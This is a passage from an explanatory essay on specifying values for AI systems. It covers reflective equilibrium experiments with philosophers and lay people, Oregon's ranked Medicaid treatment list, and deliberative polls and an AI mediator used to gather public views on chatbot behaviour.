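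The result also depends on which principles are available. If we add the exception for users who intend to kill, and Ruth starts with only her verdicts, that principle gets a perfect score. The model counts principles but ignores how complicated each one is. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list, but this gives whoever writes the list some control over the positions people reach.

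They proved that the process always stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many positions. They also ran it from 500 random starting points in an example with seven statements. In 95% of the runs, it reached the highest score possible from that starting point. In about 71% of all runs, it reached that score and the final theory implied exactly the person's commitments. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88% of runs reached the highest possible score, and about 57% of all runs ended with an exact match. Some runs stopped below the highest score because each step changes only half of the position.

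Beisbart and colleagues studied four starting points in detail. Three of them, including one that contained a contradiction, led to the same end point. The fourth supported two incompatible principles equally well and could end with either. These are tiny examples of narrow reflective equilibrium, and they assume that a person can compare every possible theory and notice every conflict, which real people can't do.

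### Philosophers who reflected and were still swayed

Professional philosophers should come closer than most people to this ideal. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether question order affects philosophers' judgments less than other people's. They gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order. One pair consisted of the usual trolley problem, in which a bystander diverts the trolley (Switch), and a version in which he stops it by pushing a heavy person into its path (Push). Schwitzgebel (2011) reports how many people in each group rated the two actions as equally good or bad.

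| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People tend to condemn pushing someone in front of the trolley whether they see that case first or second. Many who see it first then judge flipping the switch more harshly to match. Philosophers did this at least as much as other people.

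The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 46% after seeing Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to shift opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. These philosophers seem to have looked for a principle to fit their judgments, as reflective equilibrium recommends, but the order of the cases had influenced those judgments.

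They may have answered too quickly. In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. That half took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley problem compared with 49.

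The extra time did not noticeably reduce the effects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. The philosophers also answered questions modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they were described as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these problems were no less affected.

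People told to reflect were less likely than others to rate the two trolley actions equally (39% compared with 54%), but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

The evidence about principles is weaker than the evidence about cases. In the second study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first, so the earlier result did not recur. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, point out that in the 2012 study, order changed ratings of the Switch case by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. An effect of that size is unlikely to reverse a firm moral view.

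### Ordinary people who could change their answers

*Fallible but improvable*, a set of experiments presented in 2026, reports a more hopeful result. In the largest experiment, 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. People rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs, counting differences as small as one point. They then judged the cases again under one of three conditions. The inconsistency score in the table is the sum of the differences between a person's two ratings across all five pairs.

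| How people reconsidered | Average fall in inconsistency score | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen | 38% | 52% |
| Both on one screen, after assessing whether their first answers were consistent | 48% | 51% |

Showing the cases together worked significantly better than showing them one at a time. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The average score across all the pairs fell from about 5.2 to 3.2 out of a possible 25. If people had answered at random both times, some pairs would still have moved closer together, but the average would not have fallen.

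Two differences between the experiments may explain why these people improved and the philosophers didn't. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people to imagine other versions of a case, which helps only if they think of the right one, while the 2026 researchers put the matching case on the screen. The 2026 researchers also chose pairs that they considered equivalent, whereas many philosophers think pushing someone really is worse than flipping a switch, so rating those two cases differently may not be a mistake. The second difference can't explain the philosophers' answers about lives saved and deaths, because only the wording changed in those questions.

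The third difference is that the philosophers couldn't go back to earlier cases. Someone who has condemned pushing and then wants to be consistent can change only her view of the switch. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think that these order effects arise from a wish to treat like cases alike. Rehren and Blunden reply that Kumar and Campbell offer no direct evidence for this, and that other explanations exist. But the 2026 results fit the idea that going back helps, since people became more consistent even when they saw the cases again one at a time.

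The two projects also measured different things. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared people who saw the cases in different orders, while the 2026 researchers compared each person's answers with one another. Suppose Ruth sees Push first and condemns both actions after revising her answers, while her neighbour sees Switch first and approves of both after revising his. Each person's answers are now consistent, but the order of the questions still decided them. To rule this out, a specifier should vary the order and check whether people reach the same answers after revising.

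Showing cases together can also change how people judge them. In *Moral preference reversals*, people judging one case at a time thought it worse to kill someone directly to save many than to kill someone indirectly to save a few. When they saw the two cases together, they judged the indirect killing worse. Seeing both may help people notice what matters, or it may just make the number of people saved stand out.

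In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people in Britain, participants recognised inconsistency in others' moral judgments more often than in their own (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025, *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*). This may be why asking people to assess their own consistency added little in the 2026 study. A specifier could have another person, or a chatbot interviewer, show Ruth where her answers conflict and let her decide which to change.

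### Bad starting points and rival end points

Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare objected that reflective equilibrium may only make people's prejudices more consistent. In the formal model, for example, someone who starts with one vile principle and accepts everything it implies gets a perfect score, so the process leaves their views unchanged.

Defenders reply that the method excludes careless or self-interested judgments at the start, and that background theories can count against those that remain. If a racist's principle rests on false beliefs about other people, biology and history give him a reason to revise it. This reply is weaker for prejudices that don't depend on factual errors, since a person who doesn't care about strangers may have all his facts right.

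Careless judgments are also hard to exclude. Wording swayed the philosophers in the 2015 study even though they had time to think and no personal stake in the cases, and most said they were familiar with framing effects. A person who knows about a bias has reason to distrust her judgments, but she may need to see the other wording to know which ones.

A second objection is that people can reflect well and still reach different end points, as Ruth might. Brophy replies that we can compare end points as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how simple they are and how well they fit the evidence. He adds that some disagreement between reasonable people may be good. The comparison would help if one of Ruth's end points relied on a false belief about how users behave. But both have a single simple principle, and someone who cares most about confidentiality will probably think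 the first explains more.

Groups are unlikely to agree just because their members have reflected. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. A specifier who asks a thousand people to reflect should still expect to need a voting rule or some other way to combine their answers.

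### Handing the reflection to an AI

Some recent work applies reflective equilibrium to training chatbots. Brophy compares it with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles. He sees a resemblance, but says that Constitutional AI revises only the answers, to fit fixed principles. He recommends making the principles revisable too. If a rule about confidentiality kept producing answers that careful people rejected, developers would then have to consider whether the rule was wrong.

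*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against taking the comparison too literally. Training optimizes an objective that someone has already specified, while a person who reflects may revise the principles themselves. The same caution applies to Beisbart and colleagues' model, where the weights are fixed before Ruth begins.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very capable AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up closer together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

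In a simple case, this only corrects a factual mistake. A man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond would want box B if he knew the diamond was there. Ruth's case is harder because the AI would have to predict which end point she would reach after learning how often assistants raise false alarms, hearing the best arguments and thinking for perhaps many years. It would then have to do the same for everyone else. If people split evenly between the two end points, the AI would have no agreed answer about the poisoner to act on.

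The proposal avoids some limits on human reflection, since an AI could compare far more cases than a person has time for. But Ruth would no longer do the revising herself, so she might not recognise the result as hers. Critics object that nobody could check the result. Suppose the AI reports that a wiser Ruth would want it to keep the poisoner's secret, and she finds this appalling. The AI may have made an error, or she may not yet have thought of what would change her mind. The extrapolation can never correct her if she rejects every surprising result, but accepting them all leaves her with no protection against mistakes.

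Yudkowsky considered letting someone look at the outcome and veto it, which might stop an obvious disaster but would probably miss a subtle error. Researchers could also have an AI predict how people will revise their answers after a week, then ask those people. Accurate predictions would be some evidence that the AI understands how people reason, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the results of decades of reflection by people who know far more than anyone does now.

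Even accurate forecasts might not give the AI a consistent set of values to follow. In the 2026 experiments, people left more than half of their inconsistent pairs at least partly unresolved, including some they had recognised as inconsistent. To remove the remaining contradictions, the AI would have to choose which of a person's judgments to give up, and a forecast of what she would do can't settle that choice if she would keep both.

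## Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments

In 1989 Oregon set out to rank every treatment that Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes, might pay for. A commission would produce the list, the legislature would set a cutoff, and Medicaid would pay only for treatments ranked above it.

The plan followed the death of Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy who had needed a bone marrow transplant in 1987, the year the legislature stopped paying for transplants. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes the response of John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate. Only 57% of people below the poverty line qualified for Medicaid. Kitzhaber wanted to cover all of them and to save money by dropping the least effective treatments.

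The commission had 11 members: five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker, and four people representing those who use or buy health care. The legislature could decide how far down the list to fund treatments but could not change their order.

### Meetings, a telephone survey and doctors' estimates

According to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by state staff members DiPrete and Coffman, the commission held 12 hearings and about 50 group discussions around the state to learn what the public valued. Two-thirds of the people at the community meetings worked in health care, two-thirds had college degrees, and only 5% were on Medicaid. Organisations representing Medicaid patients took part, but the patients themselves, whose coverage the list would determine, were mostly absent.

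The commission also ordered a telephone survey, which reached a more representative group. In early 1990, interviewers called random numbers and completed 1,001 interviews. Respondents rated six limits on daily life and 23 symptoms from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). If someone gave the best possible state 90 and a stutter 72, the stutter counted as a loss of 0.18. The average loss was 0.055 for wearing glasses and 0.560 for being in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls.

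The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, later found that 38% of respondents contradicted themselves (*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, 1992). Some rated a symptom above the best possible state, and others rated two limitations together above one of them alone. The commission kept everyone's answers because dropping the inconsistent respondents barely changed the averages and would have made the sample less representative. Half of the respondents below the poverty line gave an inconsistent answer, compared with 37% of those above it, so dropping them would have removed a larger share of the people the programme was for.

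The design of the questions produced a stranger result. Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma counted as a loss of only 0.114, less than a third of the loss for stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea (0.370). Interviewers had asked about the stomach problems on their own, but about blackouts only in addition to being in hospital, using a wheelchair and needing help to eat. The analysts then calculated the loss from blackouts as the difference between the ratings of that state with and without them. Someone who already rates that state as terrible can't rate it much lower when blackouts are added. In an earlier Californian survey that described the conditions differently, the loss for blackouts was 0.407.

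Doctors supplied the third kind of information. Published studies covered too few treatments, so the commission asked hundreds of specialists to estimate how patients would fare with and without each treatment.

### How a tooth cap could outrank surgery

The commission first ranked treatments by what they cost for the health they produced. In outline, the calculation was:

cost per well-year = cost of treatment / (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

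A well-year is one year in good health, or a longer time in worse health that people rate as equally valuable. A treatment's gain is the quality of life patients can expect with it minus what they can expect without it. Treatments with a low cost per well-year go to the top of the list.

Suppose a tooth cap costs $50 and improves a patient's quality of life by 0.1 for five years. An operation for appendicitis costs $6,000 and gives a patient who would otherwise have died 40 years in good health.

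| | Cost | Gain | Years | Well-years | Cost per well-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $50 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | $100 |
| Appendix operation | $6,000 | 1.0 | 40 | 40 | $150 |

The operation does 80 times as much good for its patient as the tooth cap, but the cap ranks higher. If the legislature set the funding cutoff between the two, Medicaid would pay for the cap but not the operation, without which the patient would die.

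Oregon published a ranking of about 2,000 procedures in May 1990. Perry and Hotze (2011) recall in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* that the list might have led Medicaid to cover tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis. Every member of the state commission found the list unacceptable, and they abandoned it.

### Bad numbers, a bad formula or a duty to rescue

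Wrong numbers may explain why particular treatments were in the wrong place, but better numbers would only have changed which ones were, because a minor treatment can always outrank a life-saving one if it is cheap enough. An error in a single estimate could change the order. If the tooth cap in the example improved quality of life by 0.05 instead of 0.1, its cost per well-year would double to $200 and the operation would rank first. The commission had thousands of estimates like this, many based on doctors' judgment, and the rating for blackouts shows how far off a number could be.

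DiPrete and Coffman blame the formula because, in their view, it measured how cheaply doctors could fix a problem but not how much the problem mattered. The formula's defenders can answer that it worked as intended. The $6,000 for one operation would buy 120 tooth caps, which produce 60 well-years instead of the operation's 40, so anyone who wants the most health for the money should buy the caps.

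The physician David Hadorn argued in 1991 that people feel a strong duty to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, which ethicists call the rule of rescue. He thought the public would reject any ranking that ignored this duty, even one that bought the most health for the money. The outcry over Coby Howard fits this explanation. It also fits a more general principle that small benefits to many people shouldn't outweigh a very large loss to one, which is also why many people deny that mild headaches could add up to something worse than torture.

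The telephone survey could not test Hadorn's claim because interviewers asked how bad each condition was and never asked whether 120 tooth caps should come before one operation. The commission had combined the answers using a rule that respondents had never seen.

### Categories first, then changes by hand

For its second attempt, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by importance, relying mainly on what it had heard from the public. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. An appendix operation now ranked above a tooth cap, regardless of cost.

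Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by their benefits and cost. Members then moved individual treatments by hand wherever the position looked wrong to them. The finished 1991 list had more than 700 condition-treatment pairs, and the legislature funded the first 587.

The public's ratings of health states had little influence on the final order, which is largely why the contradictions in them did no harm. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that net benefit, the measure that used those ratings, had not been an important determinant of the order. When it corrected the contradictory answers and ranked the pairs by category and net benefit, about 7% of them moved by ten places or more, but none crossed the funding line.

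Like someone seeking reflective equilibrium, the commission gave up a principle that clashed with its judgments. But it seems to have rarely revised its judgments to fit a principle. DiPrete and Coffman describe many corrections to the formula's results and no case in which a member accepted a surprising result because the formula supported it. They also mention that cochlear implants later moved up the list when there was better evidence that they worked, so members' judgments could respond to medical evidence.

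### The disability objection

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way, and in August 1992 the federal government refused. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the decision. Officials found considerable evidence that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's, which conflicted with the new Americans with Disabilities Act. They argued that people without a disability systematically underrate the lives of those who have one. The commission had itself reported that people who had experienced a condition thought it less severe than others did.

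The survey counted being in a wheelchair that someone else controls as a loss of 0.560, so saving a person who would live in that state gained only 0.44 well-years per year, compared with 1 for somebody who recovered fully. Because the list ranked treatments and not patients, a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same priority as anyone else. But treatments that save people's lives and leave them disabled were valued less than those that restore full health. The categories had the same problem, since they put full recovery first and survival without full recovery third.

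Using a smaller loss would not remove the difficulty, because it would help disabled people who need life-saving care but hurt those who want treatment for the disability itself. In the Californian survey, the same condition counted as a loss of only 0.077. With that figure, saving the person's life gains 0.923 a year, but a treatment that gets someone out of the wheelchair gains only 0.077.

Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had a real but limited effect on the ranking. The federal officials pointed to the state's own analysis, in which replacing every survey value with 0.5 moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161. This is compatible with the Office of Technology Assessment's conclusion, because roughly five in six services moved fewer than 30 places, and treating every condition as equally bad is a much bigger change than correcting people's mistakes. But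 the officials wanted proof that the biased ratings had no effect, which Oregon could not give.

They also objected to changes the commission had made by hand to reflect "quality of life" and "ability to function", and to the low rank of liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis. Those transplants were at line 690, below the cut-off, while transplants for other cirrhosis were at line 366. Bodenheimer calls the reasons for the rejection somewhat questionable, and reports that some Oregonians suspected President Bush did not want to be known as the "rationing president" in an election year.

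The commission dropped the survey and made a new list. Accounts of the new method differ. Bodenheimer says it used each patient's chance of death or disability with and without treatment, while DiPrete and Coffman say federal officials would accept only two criteria, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and the plan began in February 1994.

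About 85% of the items barely changed position. Any sensible method might produce much the same order, but the same commission was also still adjusting the results. DiPrete and Coffman write that with most objective measures ruled out, members' own judgment mattered more, and that this judgment reflected many of the values people had expressed at the meetings and in the telephone survey. If so, the federal remedy removed the ratings from the formula, where anyone could inspect them, but they could still influence the list through the members' opinions.

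### A formula that needed fewer corrections

In 2006 the commission replaced the method again, and the new list took effect in January 2008. It has nine categories, each with a weight from 1 to 100, and scores every pair as follows:

score = category weight × sum of impact scores × effectiveness × need for treatment

The impact scores cover healthy life, suffering, effects on other people, how vulnerable the patients are and, in two categories, whether treatment prevents complications. Cost only breaks ties. Schizophrenia, for example, is in a category with a weight of 75. Its impact scores of 8, 4, 4 and 0 add up to 16, its effectiveness score is 3, and its need score is 1, so its total is 75 × 16 × 3 × 1, or 3,600. The total for a minor sprain is 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1, or 2.

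The new categories also reversed some of the old priorities.

| Kind of care | Rank in 1991 (of 17) | Rank in 2006 (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Maternity care | 2 | 1 |
| Preventive care for children | 4 | 2 |
| Comfort care | 7 | 5 |
| Curing an acute fatal condition | 1 | 6 |

Appendix operations are now in the sixth category, with a weight of 40, while routine dental check-ups are in the second, with a weight of 95. An operation can still rank higher, because its impact scores are much higher. The commission had put rescue first in 1991, but 15 years later it put prevention well above rescue because it reasoned that early care avoids later illness and death. If the rule of rescue is as powerful as Hadorn thought, it is surprising that this change caused so little trouble. One reason may be that it hardly affected what Medicaid paid for. Schizophrenia rose from line 159 to line 27, but the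 state covered it at both positions, and DiPrete and Coffman expected the set of uncovered treatments to stay virtually the same.

Commission members changed fewer than 5% of the lines by hand under the new method, compared with more than 70% under the old one, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013). This low rate is weak evidence that the formula reflects the public's values, because the commission chose the category weights for producing an order that seemed right in most cases, and then decided which lines needed correcting. The impact scores were also judgments, so members now did much of their judging before the list was produced instead of afterward. The new method is still an improvement, since a weight applies to every treatment in its category and outsiders can dispute it, whereas a change by hand may have no stated reason.

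Outside the commission, officials and doctors could change the result. The federal government had to approve any change to the coverage line, and since 2012 it has not let Oregon move the line to cut more treatments. Doctors sometimes chose a diagnosis above the line for a patient whose real condition was below it. Most patients belonged to health plans that received a fixed payment per member, and the plans' medical directors often approved treatments that the list excluded. Members of the public could speak at meetings but could not vote on the order.

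### The end of the ranking

In 2026 the list has 641 lines, and Medicaid covers the first 470. The federal government has told Oregon to stop using the ranking to decide coverage by 1 January 2027, and *Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026) sets out the state's draft plan for doing so. The list will keep its name and its pairs of conditions and treatments, but *The Prioritized List of Health Services and the Benefit Update Project (BUP)* (Hathi and Sandoe, 2026) explains that the pairs will no longer be ranked and there will be no coverage cutoff.

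Medicaid will instead cover any treatment that is medically necessary and falls within a covered type of care. The commission's successor will write the criteria for medical necessity, and the state and the health plans will apply them. Patients will keep their current coverage and gain some treatments that were below the list's funding line, including care for fibromyalgia and tension headaches. The state expects the change to raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7%.

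A bill to write the change into state law would have required the state health agency to consult the commission before making any significant cut. The bill met opposition and stalled in February (The Lund Report, *Rewrite of state's health care rationing law stalls in Salem*, 2026), so the agency turned to changing its own rules. Without a ranking, nobody has to state publicly that one necessary treatment matters more than another, but the state can still limit benefits when money is short.

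## Deliberative polls and what discussion does to rankings

Oregon's community meetings attracted mainly health workers and hardly any Medicaid patients. A random telephone survey avoids that problem, but many of the people it reaches have never thought about the question, and some will give the non-attitudes that Converse described. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to combine a random sample with time to think.

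### How a deliberative poll works

1. Researchers survey a random sample and invite its members to an event, usually lasting a weekend.
2. They send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, which the researchers put together at random. A moderator stops anyone from dominating and makes sure the group considers every side, but doesn't push for agreement.
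4. Each group chooses questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original survey questions again.
6. In some polls, a control group answers both surveys without attending.

The control group matters because people may change their minds for other reasons, such as something in the news. Researchers subtract its change from the participants' change:

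effect = (participants' average after − before) − (controls' average after − before)

### Removing a cycle without agreement

Suppose a deliberative poll asks when an AI assistant should report a user to the police. Rule A is never, rule B is only when a life is in danger, and rule C is whenever the user admits to a serious crime.

| Share of people | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
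| 40% | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 35% | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, A, B | C, B, A |

The rankings before discussion form the same cycle as the advice about the drunk-driving friend. The last group puts B at the bottom because users can't be sure what the assistant will report under a partial rule. During the discussion, its members decide that reporting some threats is better than reporting none, so they swap A and B. B now beats A by 60% to 40% and C by 75% to 25%. The cycle is gone, although nobody has changed their first choice.

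The economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why this works. He showed that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line, the majority ranking contains no cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Here the line runs from A, the least reporting, to C, the most. 40% of the voters favour A, 35% favour B and 25% favour C, so the median voter favours B. B beats A because the median voter and everyone further towards C prefer B, and together they are more than half. B beats C by the same argument in the other direction. Before the discussion, the voters who favour C didn't fit the line, because they preferred A, at the far end, to B, which is next to C.

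Choosing the median favourite also removes the reason to exaggerate, as taking the median of ratings does.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) suggest that discussion could produce single-peaked preferences in three steps. First, people come to see the issue in terms of one trade-off, such as cost against the environment. Second, they place the options in the same order along it. Third, each person picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. List and colleagues call this meta-agreement, because people agree on what the issue is even if they disagree about which option is best.

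Any of these steps can fail. Two people may agree that the reporting rules trade privacy against safety and still disagree about which rule protects privacy better. Discussion could also create a cycle. If the last group had started with C, B, A and then heard that partial rules leave users guessing, its members might have switched to C, A, B.

### Thirteen issues before and after discussion

List and colleagues looked for this effect in nine deliberative polls, which had asked people to rank options on 13 issues. Perfectly single-peaked preferences are unlikely in a large group, so they measured how close each group came:

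proximity to single-peakedness = people whose rankings fit the best line / all people

The best line is the order of options that fits the most people. In the reporting example, proximity rises from 75% to 100%. With three options and no ties, proximity can't fall below two-thirds, because a line fits everyone except those who rank its middle option last, and no more than a third of people rank the least common last choice last. The minimum is one-third with four options and about 13% with five.

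| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Electricity policy in Texas (six polls), sharing property tax around New Haven | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | Goals for electricity in Texas (three polls) | 31% | 42% |
| High | New Haven's airport, Australia's head of state, the British monarchy | 75% | 74% |

Proximity rose on all ten issues that had received low or moderate attention. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on property tax. The options there ran from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing, so their order was easy to see. The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice barely changed, from about 32% before discussion to 31% after. It fell on nine of the 13 issues and rose on four.

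However, all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so the study shows people moving in a direction that makes cycles less likely, but it doesn't show a cycle disappearing. The Texas goals, such as low cost, environmental quality and creating jobs, are the closest in the data to Ruth's priorities. They had no obvious order, and after the discussion the best line still fitted the rankings of only 33% to 58% of people.

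Proximity rose more among people who knew more at the end (15 percentage points on average) than among those who knew less (5 points). On the three high-attention issues, it rose by 8 points in the first group and fell by 11 in the second. This suggests that learning increases proximity, but nobody assigned people to learn more or less, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The researchers had better evidence that the event itself mattered. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed property tax first. In each group, the rise on property tax came largely or entirely around the time that group discussed it.

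The winning option changed on eight of the 13 issues, which may matter more to a specifier. Before the Australian poll, the majority winner was a republic with a directly elected president. Afterwards it was a republic with a president appointed by parliament, which was the proposal in the 1999 referendum. The winner did not change among 227 people who gave a first interview but did not attend the event. About 55% of voters rejected the proposal in the referendum. A specifier who follows the deliberators may therefore adopt a rule that most of the public, who never heard the discussion, would vote down.

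### What people said about chatbots, agents and glasses

In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and of 1,108 controls. A polling firm recruited them from online panels that people join by choice, and about 39% of those invited took part. The results are weighted by age, gender and education, but this can't correct for any unusual interest in chatbots among those who took part.

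The largest effect was in Brazil, on whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), participants' average fell from 5.08 to 4.02 while the controls' average rose slightly, giving an effect of −1.15. American participants fell by 0.97 on the same question, but American controls fell by 0.37 without any discussion, so more than a third of the apparent change was unrelated to the event.

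Changes in the control group can also make an effect look larger. In Germany, the biggest effect (1.01) was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while controls fell from 6.02 to 5.49, and the controls' fall accounts for about half of the effect. The groups started 0.7 points apart, so part of the change may have been a drift back towards a common average.

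Of the 144 comparisons with the controls, 30 were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. Discussion clearly changed some opinions, but the researchers could not detect an effect on most questions. Chang and colleagues argue that the unchanged answers are informative too, because people kept them after hearing the other side.

Fewer people answered "don't know" after the discussions. Among Germans asked whether chatbots made for amusement should be unpredictable and edgy, the share fell from 19% to 5%. Some had probably formed a view, while others may have felt they ought to have one after a whole weekend of discussion.

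The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a second forum, held in November 2025 with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, considered AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to the riskier tasks if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. The announcement gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how large any change was.

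A separate Meta forum that month asked 319 Americans about AI glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that support for letting workplaces and schools decide how people use the glasses there rose from 63% to 80%. Support for having no rules about their use in public fell from 36% to 24%. These before-and-after figures don't subtract any change among controls.

The glasses forum also shows how much work can remain after a deliberative poll. Afterwards, 68% of participants agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, and 64.5% opposed having no rules, so at least 32% held both views. The two are compatible, since someone may want a few firm rules and freedom within them, but a developer would still have to find out which rules participants wanted.

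The lab has announced a 2026 forum on agents with more companies, but it had apparently published no results by early December.

### What the companies did with the answers

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants wanted but names no product that Meta changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities, which a company can easily say about any result it likes.

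After discussion in the 2023 forum, at least 73% of participants in each country agreed that chatbots should offer friendly companionship but not romance. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations even with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and said it had removed those passages. The forum was advisory, so Meta broke no promise by writing rules that differed from its result.

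### An AI mediator that holds a vote

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers led by Michael Henry Tessler tried a different kind of deliberation. Their system, the Habermas Machine (named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas), helps a small group write a statement that all its members can endorse.

1. Each person writes down an opinion on a question.
2. An AI model drafts several possible group statements.
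3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner.
4. People criticise the winning draft, the system writes and ranks new versions, and the group votes on the results.

The Schulze method can handle cycles. It compares two options by looking for chains of majority wins between them, and a chain's strength is its narrowest majority. In the reporting example before discussion, A beats B directly with 65%. B's only chain to A goes through C. B beats C with 75% and C beats A with 60%, so the chain has a strength of 60% and A ranks above B. A also ranks above C, because A's chain to C through B has a strength of 65%, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 60%. A therefore comes first.

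More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms. Participants' views often moved closer together. Results were similar with a representative British sample.

Critics pointed out that participants never talk to one another. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, said this gives people no chance to explain their feelings and develop empathy for those who disagree. She also worried that some minorities would be too small to influence a statement that affects them badly. The system doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on something false.

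A statement that everyone endorses may also be too vague to use for value specification. People who favour all three reporting rules could probably accept "the assistant should respect privacy and take threats to life seriously", but a developer couldn't work out from it what the assistant should do about the bus driver with blackouts. The vote can't fix that, because it only chooses among the drafts the AI has written, using predicted rankings.

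### Who writes the briefing and the questions

A briefing can frame an issue just as a survey question can. If it describes a health programme only by the lives it saves, people may discuss the programme for two days without thinking about the deaths. At the AI glasses forum, 56.5% of participants prepared with a chatbot that answered only from the briefing.

Organisers usually reply that people with different views have checked the materials. Academics and civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked those for the forum on agents. The 2023 results also suggest that participants weren't simply following the briefing. Support for human-like chatbots rose from 38% to 54% in Spain but fell slightly in Germany, where people considered the same proposals.

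Discussion can weaken framing effects when group members have seen different frames. The political scientist James Druckman tested this in 2004 with problems like Tversky and Kahneman's. The effect largely disappeared when people who had read opposite wordings discussed a problem together, but discussion was less reliable at reducing it when everyone in the group had read the same wording. Since a single briefing gives everyone the same blind spots, a specifier could easily copy this approach by giving members of each small group differently worded briefings.

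Sponsors also influence which questions people consider. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and says in its account of the 2025 forum that firms across the industry were asking similar questions. Participants can put their own questions to the experts, but the survey that produces the headline results covers the organisers' proposals. A company could therefore hold a fair discussion of how its glasses should record people without asking whether it should sell them.

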